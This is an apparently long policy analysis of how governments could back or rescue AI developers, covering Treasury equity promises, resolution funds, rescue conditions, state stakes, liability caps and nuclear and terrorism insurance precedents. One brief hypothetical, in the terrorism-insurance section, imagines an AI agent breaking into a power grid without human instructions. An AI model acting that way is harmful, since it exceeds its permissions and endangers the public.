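The state can also promise new equity. The largest standing promise of this kind is the US Treasury's commitment to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies buy home loans from banks and guarantee the payments to investors, and in 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages. In July of that year Congress allowed the Treasury to buy their securities until the end of 2009. On 6 September their regulator took control of both, and the next day the Treasury signed an agreement with each.

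The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. The trigger was simple. If a company's debts exceeded its assets at the end of a quarter, the regulator could ask the Treasury for the difference, and the Treasury would generally pay within 60 days. In return, the Treasury received three things at the start:

- $1 billion of senior preferred shares in each company, which rank ahead of all its other shares and whose value rose by a dollar for every dollar drawn
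- a dividend of 10% a year on those shares, or 12% if the company did not pay in cash
- warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, covering 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing

The ordinary shareholders kept their shares but lost their dividends and most of the shares' value, while bondholders lost nothing. This was a bailout of creditors under the definition used here, and it was deliberate, because foreign central banks and American banks held the bonds.

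The Treasury doubled the limit to $200 billion for each company in May 2009. On 24 December, a week before its legal authority to buy ran out, it agreed to raise the limit by whatever the companies lost through 2012.

The 10% dividend also caused trouble. A company that has drawn 100 owes 10 a year. If it earns only 6, it has to draw another 4 to pay the dividend, and it then owes 10.4 the following year. By 2012 the two companies owed about $19 billion a year in dividends and had sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay them. That August, the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with one that took nearly all of each company's profits. The housing market was already recovering, and in 2013 alone the companies paid about $130 billion.

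Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew $191 billion from the Treasury and had paid it $301 billion by 2019, when it began letting them keep their profits to rebuild capital. None of the payments reduced what they owed on the preferred shares. Shareholders sued over the 2012 change to the payment terms. The Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the regulator had acted within its powers, though a jury awarded some shareholders $612 million in 2023 for a breach of good faith.

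The $110 billion difference makes the agreements look like a good investment partly because the further losses that the Treasury had promised to cover never came. The Treasury also waived the fee that the agreements allowed it to charge for that promise. The agreements worked as a rescue, in that mortgage lending continued, but failed as an exit plan, since both companies were still under government control more than 16 years later.

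The trigger for an AI developer would need to be based on its cash, because Treasury officials would find a model's value harder to check than a mortgage's. Recovery would also be less likely, because an old AI model does not regain value as mortgages did when house prices rose again. $100 billion would pay Anthropic's computing bills for about 17 months at the rate due over the year to September 2027.

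### Europe's bank-funded reserve

The Treasury used taxpayers' money, whereas banks in the euro area pay in advance into the Single Resolution Fund, which a European authority can use when it closes or restructures a bank. Each bank's contribution was based on its liabilities, excluding its own capital and insured deposits, multiplied by a risk factor between 0.8 and 1.5. Collection began in 2016, and the fund reached its target of 1% of insured deposits at the end of 2023, when it held about €78 billion.

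Before the fund can absorb losses, owners and creditors must bear losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's liabilities and capital combined. The fund can then normally contribute up to 5% of that total. If a bank with €100 billion of liabilities and capital needed €11 billion, the owners and creditors would bear €8 billion and the fund €3 billion. If it needed €15 billion, the fund would pay €5 billion and creditors would bear the remaining €2 billion. If the fund runs short, the authority can charge the surviving banks more afterwards.

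By 2025 the fund had never paid for a bank's resolution. One reason is that imposing losses on owners and creditors is sometimes enough. When Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the authority wiped out its shares and junior debt and sold it to Santander for €1. Another reason is that governments can bypass the rules. That same month, the authority decided that two failing banks in the Veneto region did not meet the test for European resolution. Italy closed them under its own insolvency law and spent about €4.8 billion of public money, sparing senior bondholders a loss.

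The fund is also too small for the biggest failures. BNP Paribas has a balance sheet of about €2.7 trillion, and 5% of that is more than the whole fund. The problem would be worse with AI developers because so few companies would pay the levy. A 2% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its 2026 pace of about $44 billion a year, would take over four years to raise the $3.7 billion that the hypothetical developer needed in its first 20 days of bankruptcy. Saving such a company with all its contracts intact would cost $31 billion a year, which a levy on a handful of rivals could not cover. A fund of this kind therefore makes sense for keeping a failed developer's services running, but makes little sense for keeping a developer solvent.

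The European Union limits how often a government can help companies outside finance. Under the European Commission's 2014 guidelines, rescue aid takes the form of loans or guarantees for up to six months. A company that has received rescue or restructuring aid normally cannot receive more for ten years, a rule known as "one time, last time". The main exceptions are restructuring aid that follows directly from the rescue, and exceptional events that the company could not foresee and did not cause. A large company must also usually cover at least half of its restructuring costs from its own resources or private investors.

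The rule would address Scherer's concern that a rescued AI company might soon need another rescue, but enforcement is slow. Italy lent the airline Alitalia €900 million in 2017, and the Commission did not rule the loan illegal until September 2021. A month later a new state-owned airline, ITA, took over much of the business, and the Commission decided that ITA did not have to repay the money.

### Which conditions a government can enforce

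Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he would not approve a rescue of AI companies unless "vigorous oversight" was in place "ahead of time". Setting oversight first makes practical sense because a government has the most bargaining power before it pays, and in past rescues some conditions held up much better than others after the payment.

| Condition | Precedent | What happened | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
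| Owners lose first | Northern Rock, 2008 | A valuer put the shares at zero and the courts agreed | Yes, if a law sets the valuation rule |
| Warrants | Chrysler, 1979 | The Treasury sold them for $311 million | Yes |
| Pay limits | US rescues of 2008–09 | The Treasury allowed many exceptions | Partly |
| Required spending | RBS and Lloyds, 2009 | Both missed their business-lending targets in the first year | Weakly |
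| Access for inspectors | US nuclear plants | Inspectors work on site at every operating plant | Yes, under a licence |
| Limits on a risky activity | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Both shrank their mortgage holdings as agreed | Yes, if officials can measure it |

When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock, the law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support. Shareholders argued that this made a zero valuation inevitable, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in 2012. By contrast, the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra in 2009, and when the company ran into trouble, it let existing investors who put in another $75 million be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra went bankrupt months later. A promise that owners lose first is therefore safer in a statute than in a contract that officials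 can renegotiate.

Warrants are easy to enforce but need careful drafting. Chrysler asked the Treasury to give up its warrants once the company had recovered, but the Treasury auctioned them. The Energy Department's warrants in Tesla lapsed when the carmaker repaid its $465 million loan early in 2013, so taxpayers did not benefit from the rise in its share price.

Pay limits can conflict with existing contracts. AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses in March 2009, six months after its rescue, because it had promised them earlier. In 2012 the Treasury approved pay rises for 18 executives at AIG, General Motors and the lender Ally, according to the rescue programme's inspector general. A developer's executives could sign a waiver of any conflicting pay terms before the government commits any money. Limits on other staff could do harm, because the engineers who guard the model weights can easily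 find work at a rival.

A duty to spend on safety resembles the British lending pledges, because the company decides what counts. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require developers to devote minimum shares of their computing to outside customers and to safety research, preferably published. The proposal is for a regulation, but a support contract could include the same requirement. Inspectors would need to judge whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable is safety research or product development, and many experiments are both.

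Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests conditions that are easier to check. In return for public money or computing, the state could obtain warrants, a share of revenue, and a commitment from the developer to keep critical public-sector systems running. It could also have a third party hold copies of safety documents or essential model infrastructure, an arrangement an official can verify in a day.

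Inspectors' power depends on whether it comes from regulation or from a loan agreement. The US nuclear regulator can shut a plant that turns inspectors away. A government that is only a lender would have to declare the developer in default, which could cause the failure it was paying to prevent. It can keep some leverage by paying in instalments, each conditional on the previous quarter's inspections. The outside audits in the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September (mentioned in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*) could become one of the conditions.

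No rescue has included a halt to risky training. The closest precedent is the limit on Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's own mortgage holdings, which was lowered every year until it reached $250 billion for each company. The limit worked because the holdings appeared in audited accounts. Computing use can also be measured, but an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many are running.

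### Paying for a safety pause

A government might want to pay a developer to pause training so that researchers could make its models safer. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published a plan to fund such a pause. The published proposals would require a pause and leave the developer to pay for it.

They differ in what happens to the developer's computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several versions. The table applies three of them to an imaginary developer that now uses 30% of its computing power for customers, 5% for safety research and 65% for making its models more capable.

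| Rule | Customers | Safety research | Capability research | What inspectors would have to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, everything for customers | 100% | 0% | 0% | That any computing customers don't use stands idle |
| Pause with safety research | 30% | 70% | 0% | That capability research has stopped and the safety computing is really for safety |
| Safety minimum of 15%, no pause | 20% | 15% | 65% | How the developer classifies its computing, and what safety research it publishes |

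The second version would give researchers 14 times as much computing for safety as before. It is uncertain whether they could use it well, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* stresses that the regulator must commit before it knows how productive the research will be. A government that was also paying would be committing public money under the same uncertainty.

The hypothetical developer in the bankruptcy example shows what the payment would be for. If it could not cancel its computing for training and research, it would lose $85 million a day whether it paused or not, or about $7.7 billion over 90 days. The pause would add to its losses only later, if customers left for a rival's newer model. Losing a tenth of its $100 million daily revenue for a year would cost it about $3.7 billion.

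A funded pause would therefore make the most sense for a developer that was already losing money and training a dangerous model to win back investors. It would also give developers an incentive to build models alarming enough that they would receive public money to stop. Lending the money, with warrants attached, would weaken that incentive. Foreign competition also limits how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, so a much longer pause by American developers could erase that lead.

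### Buying what is left

Other proposals would spend public money after a crash without preserving the company. In *After the AI Crash*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies or the financial firms that lose money on them, and that it should get something in return, such as shares, for any relief it does give.

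Ramzanali would have public bodies buy data centres at bankruptcy auctions and turn them into a public cloud, a computing service that the government runs and offers at a reasonable price. The National Science Foundation already runs a pilot that gives researchers access to public and commercial computing. Congress could authorise the national laboratories and state computing centres behind such programmes to bid for stranded data centres. Ramzanali warns these bidders not to push up the price of assets that nobody else wants. He would also have Congress pay for AI research that companies might abandon, in areas such as medicine and weather forecasting.

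When he wrote in March, Ramzanali cited 2025 revenue of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Revenue has grown so much since then that a crash looks less certain than he suggests, though the plan would work as well after a later one. The plan's running costs need more attention, because a one-gigawatt data centre uses about $600 million of electricity a year at $70 per megawatt-hour and its chips would soon need replacing. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* recommends that agencies look into buying distressed energy infrastructure, which could be better value than data centres because power plants and grid connections last for decades.

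A hospital's software needs a particular model as well as chips, so a public cloud would not keep it working. To cover this gap, New Consensus proposes a legal category of "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" for major providers of AI and computing. If one failed, the government would have to convert it into a public research utility and could neither bail it out nor break it up for sale. Levies on the industry would fund the conversion. The government would pay only for physical infrastructure and proven intellectual property, not for expected growth, so most shareholders would be wiped out.

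The valuation rule is sensible, and Northern Rock suggests that courts might accept it, although American courts would apply the US Constitution's requirement of just compensation. But developers lease most of their computing, so there may be little physical infrastructure to buy. The new utility would have to take over the leases or negotiate new ones, and the suppliers would know that the law forbade the utility to close. The levy also has a weakness, because the companies paying it would be in the same crash.

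In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them. They would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay or leave.

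They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this, but none of these has to run a service the size of ChatGPT. The pay rule also fits badly with the model they chose, because contractors operate 16 of the US energy department's 17 national laboratories, and most of the staff at those 16 are outside the civil-service pay scale.

They also call the models "basically commodities", with free alternatives only a few months behind, while calling the companies "too valuable to let die". These claims are in tension. If customers can easily switch to a free model, the public loses little when a developer closes. If they can't, investors would probably still want to own the developer. Nationalisation makes most sense between these two cases, when a service is essential but its provider cannot charge enough to cover its costs. Anthropic's $2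 trillion stock-market debut in November suggests that investors do not think the company is in that position now.

### Talks about government stakes

While these writers planned for a collapse, the Trump administration was discussing taking shares in healthy companies. Altman first raised the idea with the administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share of AI's growth, and by June Trump said that the public could "essentially become a partner". In July press reports said the stake in OpenAI under discussion was 5%. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports that Altman wanted other leading developers to contribute the same percentage. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks.

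In a TIME interview in the autumn, Trump firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories but said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. On 24 November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. White House officials said on 1 December that people should take the remark seriously, though Trump had not raised the idea with Nvidia, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. The coverage to early December mentions no signed deal with any of the three companies.

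A stake in Nvidia would also need a new method. In August 2025 the government got 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting $8.9 billion of grants and other support that it had awarded but not yet paid. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the government has given Nvidia no equivalent funding to convert. OpenAI could donate shares, but American Action Forum's *AI* argues that Congress would first have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the proceeds.

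Donated shares would not help keep OpenAI solvent, because the company would receive no money for them. A 5% stake is worth about $62 billion at its latest valuation, or roughly $180 for each American, but would be worth very little if the company failed. The plan therefore commits OpenAI to sharing its success without making anyone responsible for paying for its collapse. Senator Sanders's bill works the same way on a larger scale, giving the government half of each large AI company.

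### Would a state shareholder be more lenient?

Quartz reports Elizabeth Warren's objection that owning part of OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government a strong reason to rescue the company and, in the meantime, to regulate its safety less strictly. The evidence for these two claims differs.

The first effect shows up in the earlier rescue example, in which the government stepped in only if failure would do more than 75 of damage. Suppose the rescue would also restore 40 of value to the existing shares. With the 5% stake that OpenAI discussed, the government would recover 2, and this financial gain alone would lower its threshold only slightly, to 73. With half the shares, as under Sanders's bill, it would recover 20, and the threshold would fall to 55.

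Politics could matter more. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the administration's Intel stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion in a selloff. Trump has boasted of the gain, so a total loss would be embarrassing for him to explain.

Research on other companies partly supports Warren. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell, 2006) studied 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries and found that governments were more likely to rescue them than similar companies without connections. The connections were mostly personal, such as a director who sat in parliament. Ginka Borisova, Veljko Fotak and colleagues (2015) studied government shareholdings and found that companies with a state shareholder generally paid more to borrow in normal times,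 which suggests that lenders expected political interference. These companies generally paid less during the financial crisis, which suggests that lenders expected a rescue.

Still, a government can favour a company without owning any of it. The White House helped restore Nvidia's chief executive in November although it held no Nvidia shares. A small government stake probably adds little to the chance of a rescue if officials already regard the developer as strategic.

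The claim about regulation has stronger support. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did. But these were mostly wholly public bodies, and a fine on a town's water company falls on the town's residents. A government with a 5% stake in a company would bear only a twentieth of a fine. Independent regulators can also impose large fines on companies the state owns. In 2013, when the British government owned about four-fifths of RBS, Britain's financial regulator fined the bank £87.5 million for rigging interest rates.

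American regulators may have less independence, and the administration has built its portfolio without a clear structure. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports, citing the free-market Cato Institute, that Congress did not approve the stakes. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage. House and Senate Democrats, who will control Congress from January, have already asked for documents on several of the deals.

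If the government held stakes in every AI developer, the directors it appointed could also lead the companies to stop competing. The American Action Forum notes that, to prevent this, US law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. Government directors would have reason to oppose any safety rule that lowered the value of all the companies at once, whereas a shareholder in a single developer would have no such reason if the rule hurt its rivals more.

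Kalash accepts that a state shareholder may become less willing to investigate or regulate, and proposes separating the roles. A separate fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would not help manage the shares. The Intel stake partly resembles this arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* describes it as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. But passive shares still lose value when a regulator acts, and a holder without information rights gets no early warning of trouble.

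Kalash would also rule out automatic rescues. Congress could make that commitment more credible by requiring the fund to cancel its existing shares in the developer before the government put in any money. The government would then recover nothing on those shares by rescuing the developer, and its threshold in the example would return to 75.

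## Public cover for harm to third parties

A government could own half of an AI developer and still have no plan for paying people injured by the developer's models. After a large enough disaster, the developer's own money would not cover the victims' claims.

### When a developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion in damages, and there is a 1% chance each year that its model causes a $40 billion disaster. A safety measure costing $120 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would save society $200 million a year on average (0.5% of $40 billion), so it is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so the measure saves it only $50 million a year. Because the developer is judgment-proof, it has no financial reason to buy the measure. If the disaster happens, the victims get at most a quarter of what the developer owes them.

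If the state pays the other $30 billion, the victims benefit and the shareholders can still lose everything. The state would normally take over the victims' claims and try to collect from the developer. The payment helps the shareholders if the state gives up those claims, or if a law has already capped what the developer owes.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, supports capping developers' liability. He would make developers liable for catastrophes, and for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, even if nobody proves they were careless. Victims could not sue anyone else, such as a hospital that used the model. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance up to that cap. Trout argues that without a cap the premiums would be prohibitive.

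Whether a cap subsidises a developer depends on how much the developer could pay without it. A $16 billion cap with compulsory insurance would raise the expected cost to the developer with $10 billion from $100 million to $160 million a year. A developer with $100 billion would otherwise face the full expected cost of $400 million a year, so the same cap would save it $240 million.

Trout would therefore set the cap well above what developers could pay. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. The largest developers have become far richer since he wrote. Anthropic could probably pay for a $40 billion disaster today, despite its large computing bills. Given its market value, it might even gain from a $200 billion cap. But its shares would lose much of their value after a catastrophe, so nobody can say exactly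 what it could pay. Officials would have to review any cap often.

### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American precedent for capped liability. Congress passed it because private companies would not build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. The amounts below were last adjusted in 2023 and 2024.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
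| First | Private insurers, through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, whoever caused the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion |
| Above both | Nobody automatically | Whatever Congress approves |

The reactor owners promise to pay after an accident rather than paying into a fund beforehand. They would pay in instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor a year, so the second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can borrow from the Treasury to pay victims sooner and repay the loan from later instalments.

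Liability stops at about $16.3 billion, the total of the two layers. The Act does not make the government pay the rest automatically, though people often describe it that way. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president has 90 days to send Congress plans for full compensation and suggestions for raising the money, which can include charges on the industry. Under the Act, Congress will take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, but victims could not force it to vote for the money. The Supreme Court nevertheless relied partly on an earlier version of this promise when it upheld the liability cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

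The misunderstanding probably comes from the scheme's early years. In 1957 insurers provided $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later decided that the reactor owners' pool would replace the government's share, and by 1982 the pool was large enough to do so completely. The government still indemnifies contractors at the Energy Department's own nuclear sites.

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to reactor owners. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The differences come mostly from assumptions about very rare accidents. The value of an AI cap would be even harder to estimate.

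### Terrorism insurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 contains a firmer federal promise. It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the Treasury to share the losses.

| Term | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the lines covered |
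| Federal share | 80% of losses above the deductible |
| Cap | $100 billion of insured losses a year; Congress decides what happens above that |
| Recoupment | A surcharge on commercial insurance policies, compulsory in some cases and optional in others |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, under the 2019 extension |

An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If its terrorism losses are $1.2 billion, it pays the $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million.

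Recoupment depends on how much of the loss insurers have borne. If their share is below an industry threshold, based on their combined deductibles in recent years, the Treasury must recover its payments up to that threshold, plus 40% of that amount. It may choose to recover payments above the threshold. The money is recovered through a surcharge, which businesses that bought no terrorism cover also pay.

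The terrorism insurance programme would not pay for most AI disasters. The Treasury secretary can certify only acts by people who meant to coerce the American public or influence the government. That could include a terrorist using a model to attack a power grid, but not an agent breaking into the grid without human instructions. The programme also covers only people who have insurance. Price-Anderson is therefore the closer precedent for compensating injured third parties, while the terrorism law is the better precedent for a public payment that does not need a new vote in Congress.

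### A $40 billion loss in three layers

An AI scheme could combine the two. Suppose insurers pay the first $1 billion of the $40 billion disaster, a pool of five developers pays the next $15 billion in equal shares, and the government pays the remaining $24 billion. The government then recovers its $24 billion from the same developers.

Each developer pays $3 billion to the pool and later $4.8 billion to the government. If the government recovered the $4.8 billion over ten years at 4% interest, each developer would pay about $590 million a year. That would be about 1.3% of Anthropic's revenue at this year's pace. The first layer may be the hardest to fill, because insurers currently limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and would have to combine their money to offer $1 billion.

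One of the five developers may be insolvent when payment is due. It could well be the one that caused the disaster, since its customers and investors might leave at once. The table shows the outcome under three rules, in billions of dollars and excluding interest.

| | All five can pay | One cannot, and the government covers its share | One cannot, and the other four cover its share | One cannot, but its share was already in a trust |
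|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool | 15 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Government | 24 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| Each solvent developer pays the pool | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Each solvent developer repays the government | 4.8 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 |
| Total for each solvent developer | 7.8 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9 |

The surviving developers pay $9.75 billion whether they cover the missing share immediately or the government covers it and charges them later, so the choice mainly affects when they pay. Asking four developers for another $750 million each during a crash could make a second one insolvent, so the government should probably pay first. Money held in a trust reduces the survivors' bill, but they must still cover the insolvent developer's part of the recoupment.

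Nuclear regulators have planned for this problem by requiring reactor owners to show every year that they could pay their instalments. If an owner defaults, the commission can guarantee the payment, claim the plant and its revenue as security, and revoke the licence. A developer that leases its chips owns much less that a regulator could seize, so a deposit matters more for AI than for nuclear power.

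The layers pay the victims in full, but they do not make the developer more careful. The developer's insurance, pool share and recoupment come to $8.8 billion if the premium reflects the risk. Halving the chance of disaster therefore saves the developer $44 million a year, slightly less than the $50 million it would save with no scheme. Its four rivals would together save $156 million, which brings the total for the five to $200 million. The five therefore have good reason to insist on the $120 million safety measure, but only if the pool's rules let them inspect one another and enforce it.

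### Trout's compulsory programme

Trout proposes another solution, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which would charge a compulsory fee on large training runs. Every developer that trains a model above a set threshold of "effective compute" would have to join. Effective compute is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become, so developers could not stay below the threshold simply by finding better algorithms.

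A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts and developers that uses the Bayesian Truth Serum. The agency would turn the answers into a scale of fees that rises with effective compute and stays fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later. For instance, if a training run had a 0.5% chance of costing the government $24 billion, a fee equal to the expected cost would be $120 million. A developer could not start a training run without taking part in the latest survey.

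If a yearly charge of this kind replaced recoupment in the example, the safety measure would save the developer $140 million a year: $120 million from the lower charge and $20 million from its own share of the other two layers. Buying it would then make financial sense. But this requires a fee that falls when the developer adopts the measure, and a fee based only on effective compute would not. Two developers training equally large models would pay the same even if one protected its weights much better. The survey questions would have to cover safeguards or individual developers. A fee per run also doesn't reflect how many people later use the model.

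Trout would spend the fees on public programmes, particularly safety research that developers need to lower their risks, rather than save them to pay victims. Each developer would choose projects to support, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gives a project $20 million, the total is $20 million and the government adds nothing. If five developers give $4 million each, the total is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)², or $100 million, so the government adds $80 million.

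The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund. It also rewards collusion, because developers can collect public money by agreeing to support one another's projects. Trout recognises this danger, and it would be serious with only five contributors. Because the fees would be spent, the Treasury would have to find the whole $24 billion after a disaster. His programme would therefore mainly discourage risk, and would need a separate legal promise to pay victims promptly. He would include an expiry date or gradually shift responsibility to private companies, as Congress did with nuclear power.

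### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extra damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $1 billion. If there is a 5% chance that the same dangerous behaviour first causes an accident the developer can pay for, a court would add $20 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then face expected extra damages of $1 billion (5% of $20 billion) before it released the model.

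This approach is attractive because nobody has to set a fee before anything has gone wrong, and the court can study a real accident. But the 5% and the 1 in 10,000 would still be guesses. If the 5% were 1% instead, the award would have to be $100 billion.

Trout objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way and that the awards might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The second objection is strong because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of harm, Weil's award would be 200 times that amount. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance so that they can pay, but California and New York generally forbid insurance for punitive damages.

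Even if courts accepted the awards, most of the money would usually go to the victims of the smaller accident, and nothing would be set aside for a later catastrophe. Weil's plan could complement a compensation fund but could not replace one. Trout's fee looks more workable because a developer would know the cost before training a model, though the fee's accuracy would depend on the survey used to set it.

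### A mutual owned by the developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurance makes companies more careful even though it pays for their mistakes. Trout argues that insurance could help if something already makes companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race for customers or overconfident founders. Whether insurers do make them more careful depends on the companies, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and how the market works.

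He expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people who are not customers, because competition already punishes companies whose products fail their buyers. He thinks the best arrangement for AI is a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires developers to buy this cover.

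The law would also have to prohibit pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure. A developer with a captive would pay premiums to itself, and no outsider would have money at stake. Trout prefers this narrow requirement to a broad one that makes companies buy small amounts of cover from whichever insurer they like. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little or accept paperwork as proof of safety. They also have little reason to pay for research that their competitors can use.

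In the three-layer example, the rivals have a $156 million interest in the safety measure, and a mutual could make that measure an enforceable rule. It could inspect each developer, charge careless members more and refuse to cover a model until its developer fixed a flaw. Because the law would require cover, a refusal would stop the model's release.

The same arrangement gives four developers power over a fifth. They might delay a rival's model for commercial reasons, and a developer would be reluctant to let competitors see its security weaknesses. Independent inspectors who reported only a price and a list of required repairs would reduce both problems. A mutual would do less to spread the financial risk, since the same crash could leave all its members in financial trouble.

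### What insurance did for safety and private cover

Nuclear power provides most of the evidence that insurers can improve safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from accidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout recounts that the institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. He reports that researchers have found the institute very effective.

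The case studies he cites do not isolate what insurance contributed. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but federal regulators had also tightened their rules, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. The mutual mainly insures the utilities' own property, while a separate pool of commercial insurers covers harm to the public. In the institute's early years, most utilities had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor, which AI developers cannot do as easily.

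There is little evidence that terrorism insurance has improved safety. The federal government charges insurers nothing in advance for its cover, and the Congressional Budget Office has argued that this gives property owners less reason to protect their buildings or build in safer places. Cyber insurance is probably closer to AI, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) use its record to argue that liability and insurance will do only a limited amount for AI safety.

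Public cover can also crowd out private insurance by offering the same protection more cheaply. In the terrorism market, the early effect seems to have been the opposite. According to the insurance broker Marsh, the share of large American businesses with terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to around 60% a few years later. Insurers kept selling cover as the government shifted more of the risk to them, raising each insurer's deductible from 7% to 20% of premiums and eventually cutting its own share of losses from 90% to 80%.

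The government's free protection against the largest losses may still crowd out private cover. Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and colleagues (2004) studied how share prices reacted as Congress moved towards passing the 2002 law. Shares in the industries it was supposed to help, such as construction and property, mostly fell. One of their explanations was that the law got in the way of better private solutions. Another was that investors had expected more generous government help after an attack without the law.

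The private layer of nuclear insurance has not kept up with inflation. It started at $60 million, or about $700 million in today's money, and is now $500 million. Public cover may have crowded out private insurance, but the reactor owners' pool also reduced the need for more commercial cover. A public scheme can bring private money back. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism insurer, has had government backing since 1993, and in 2015 it began paying private reinsurers to take part of its risk. An AI programme could similarly offer some of its public layer to private insurers every year.

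### The White House and liability for cyberattacks

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that in October 2026 the White House wanted lawsuits, instead of new rules, to keep AI safe. Experts warned that American law might not cover agents that act without human instructions. That would be a serious weakness in relying on courts, because a victim who cannot prove that anyone is liable may get nothing, even from a rich developer.

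On 12 November the president's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report cyberattacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Whether the White House has published the recommendation is unconfirmed.

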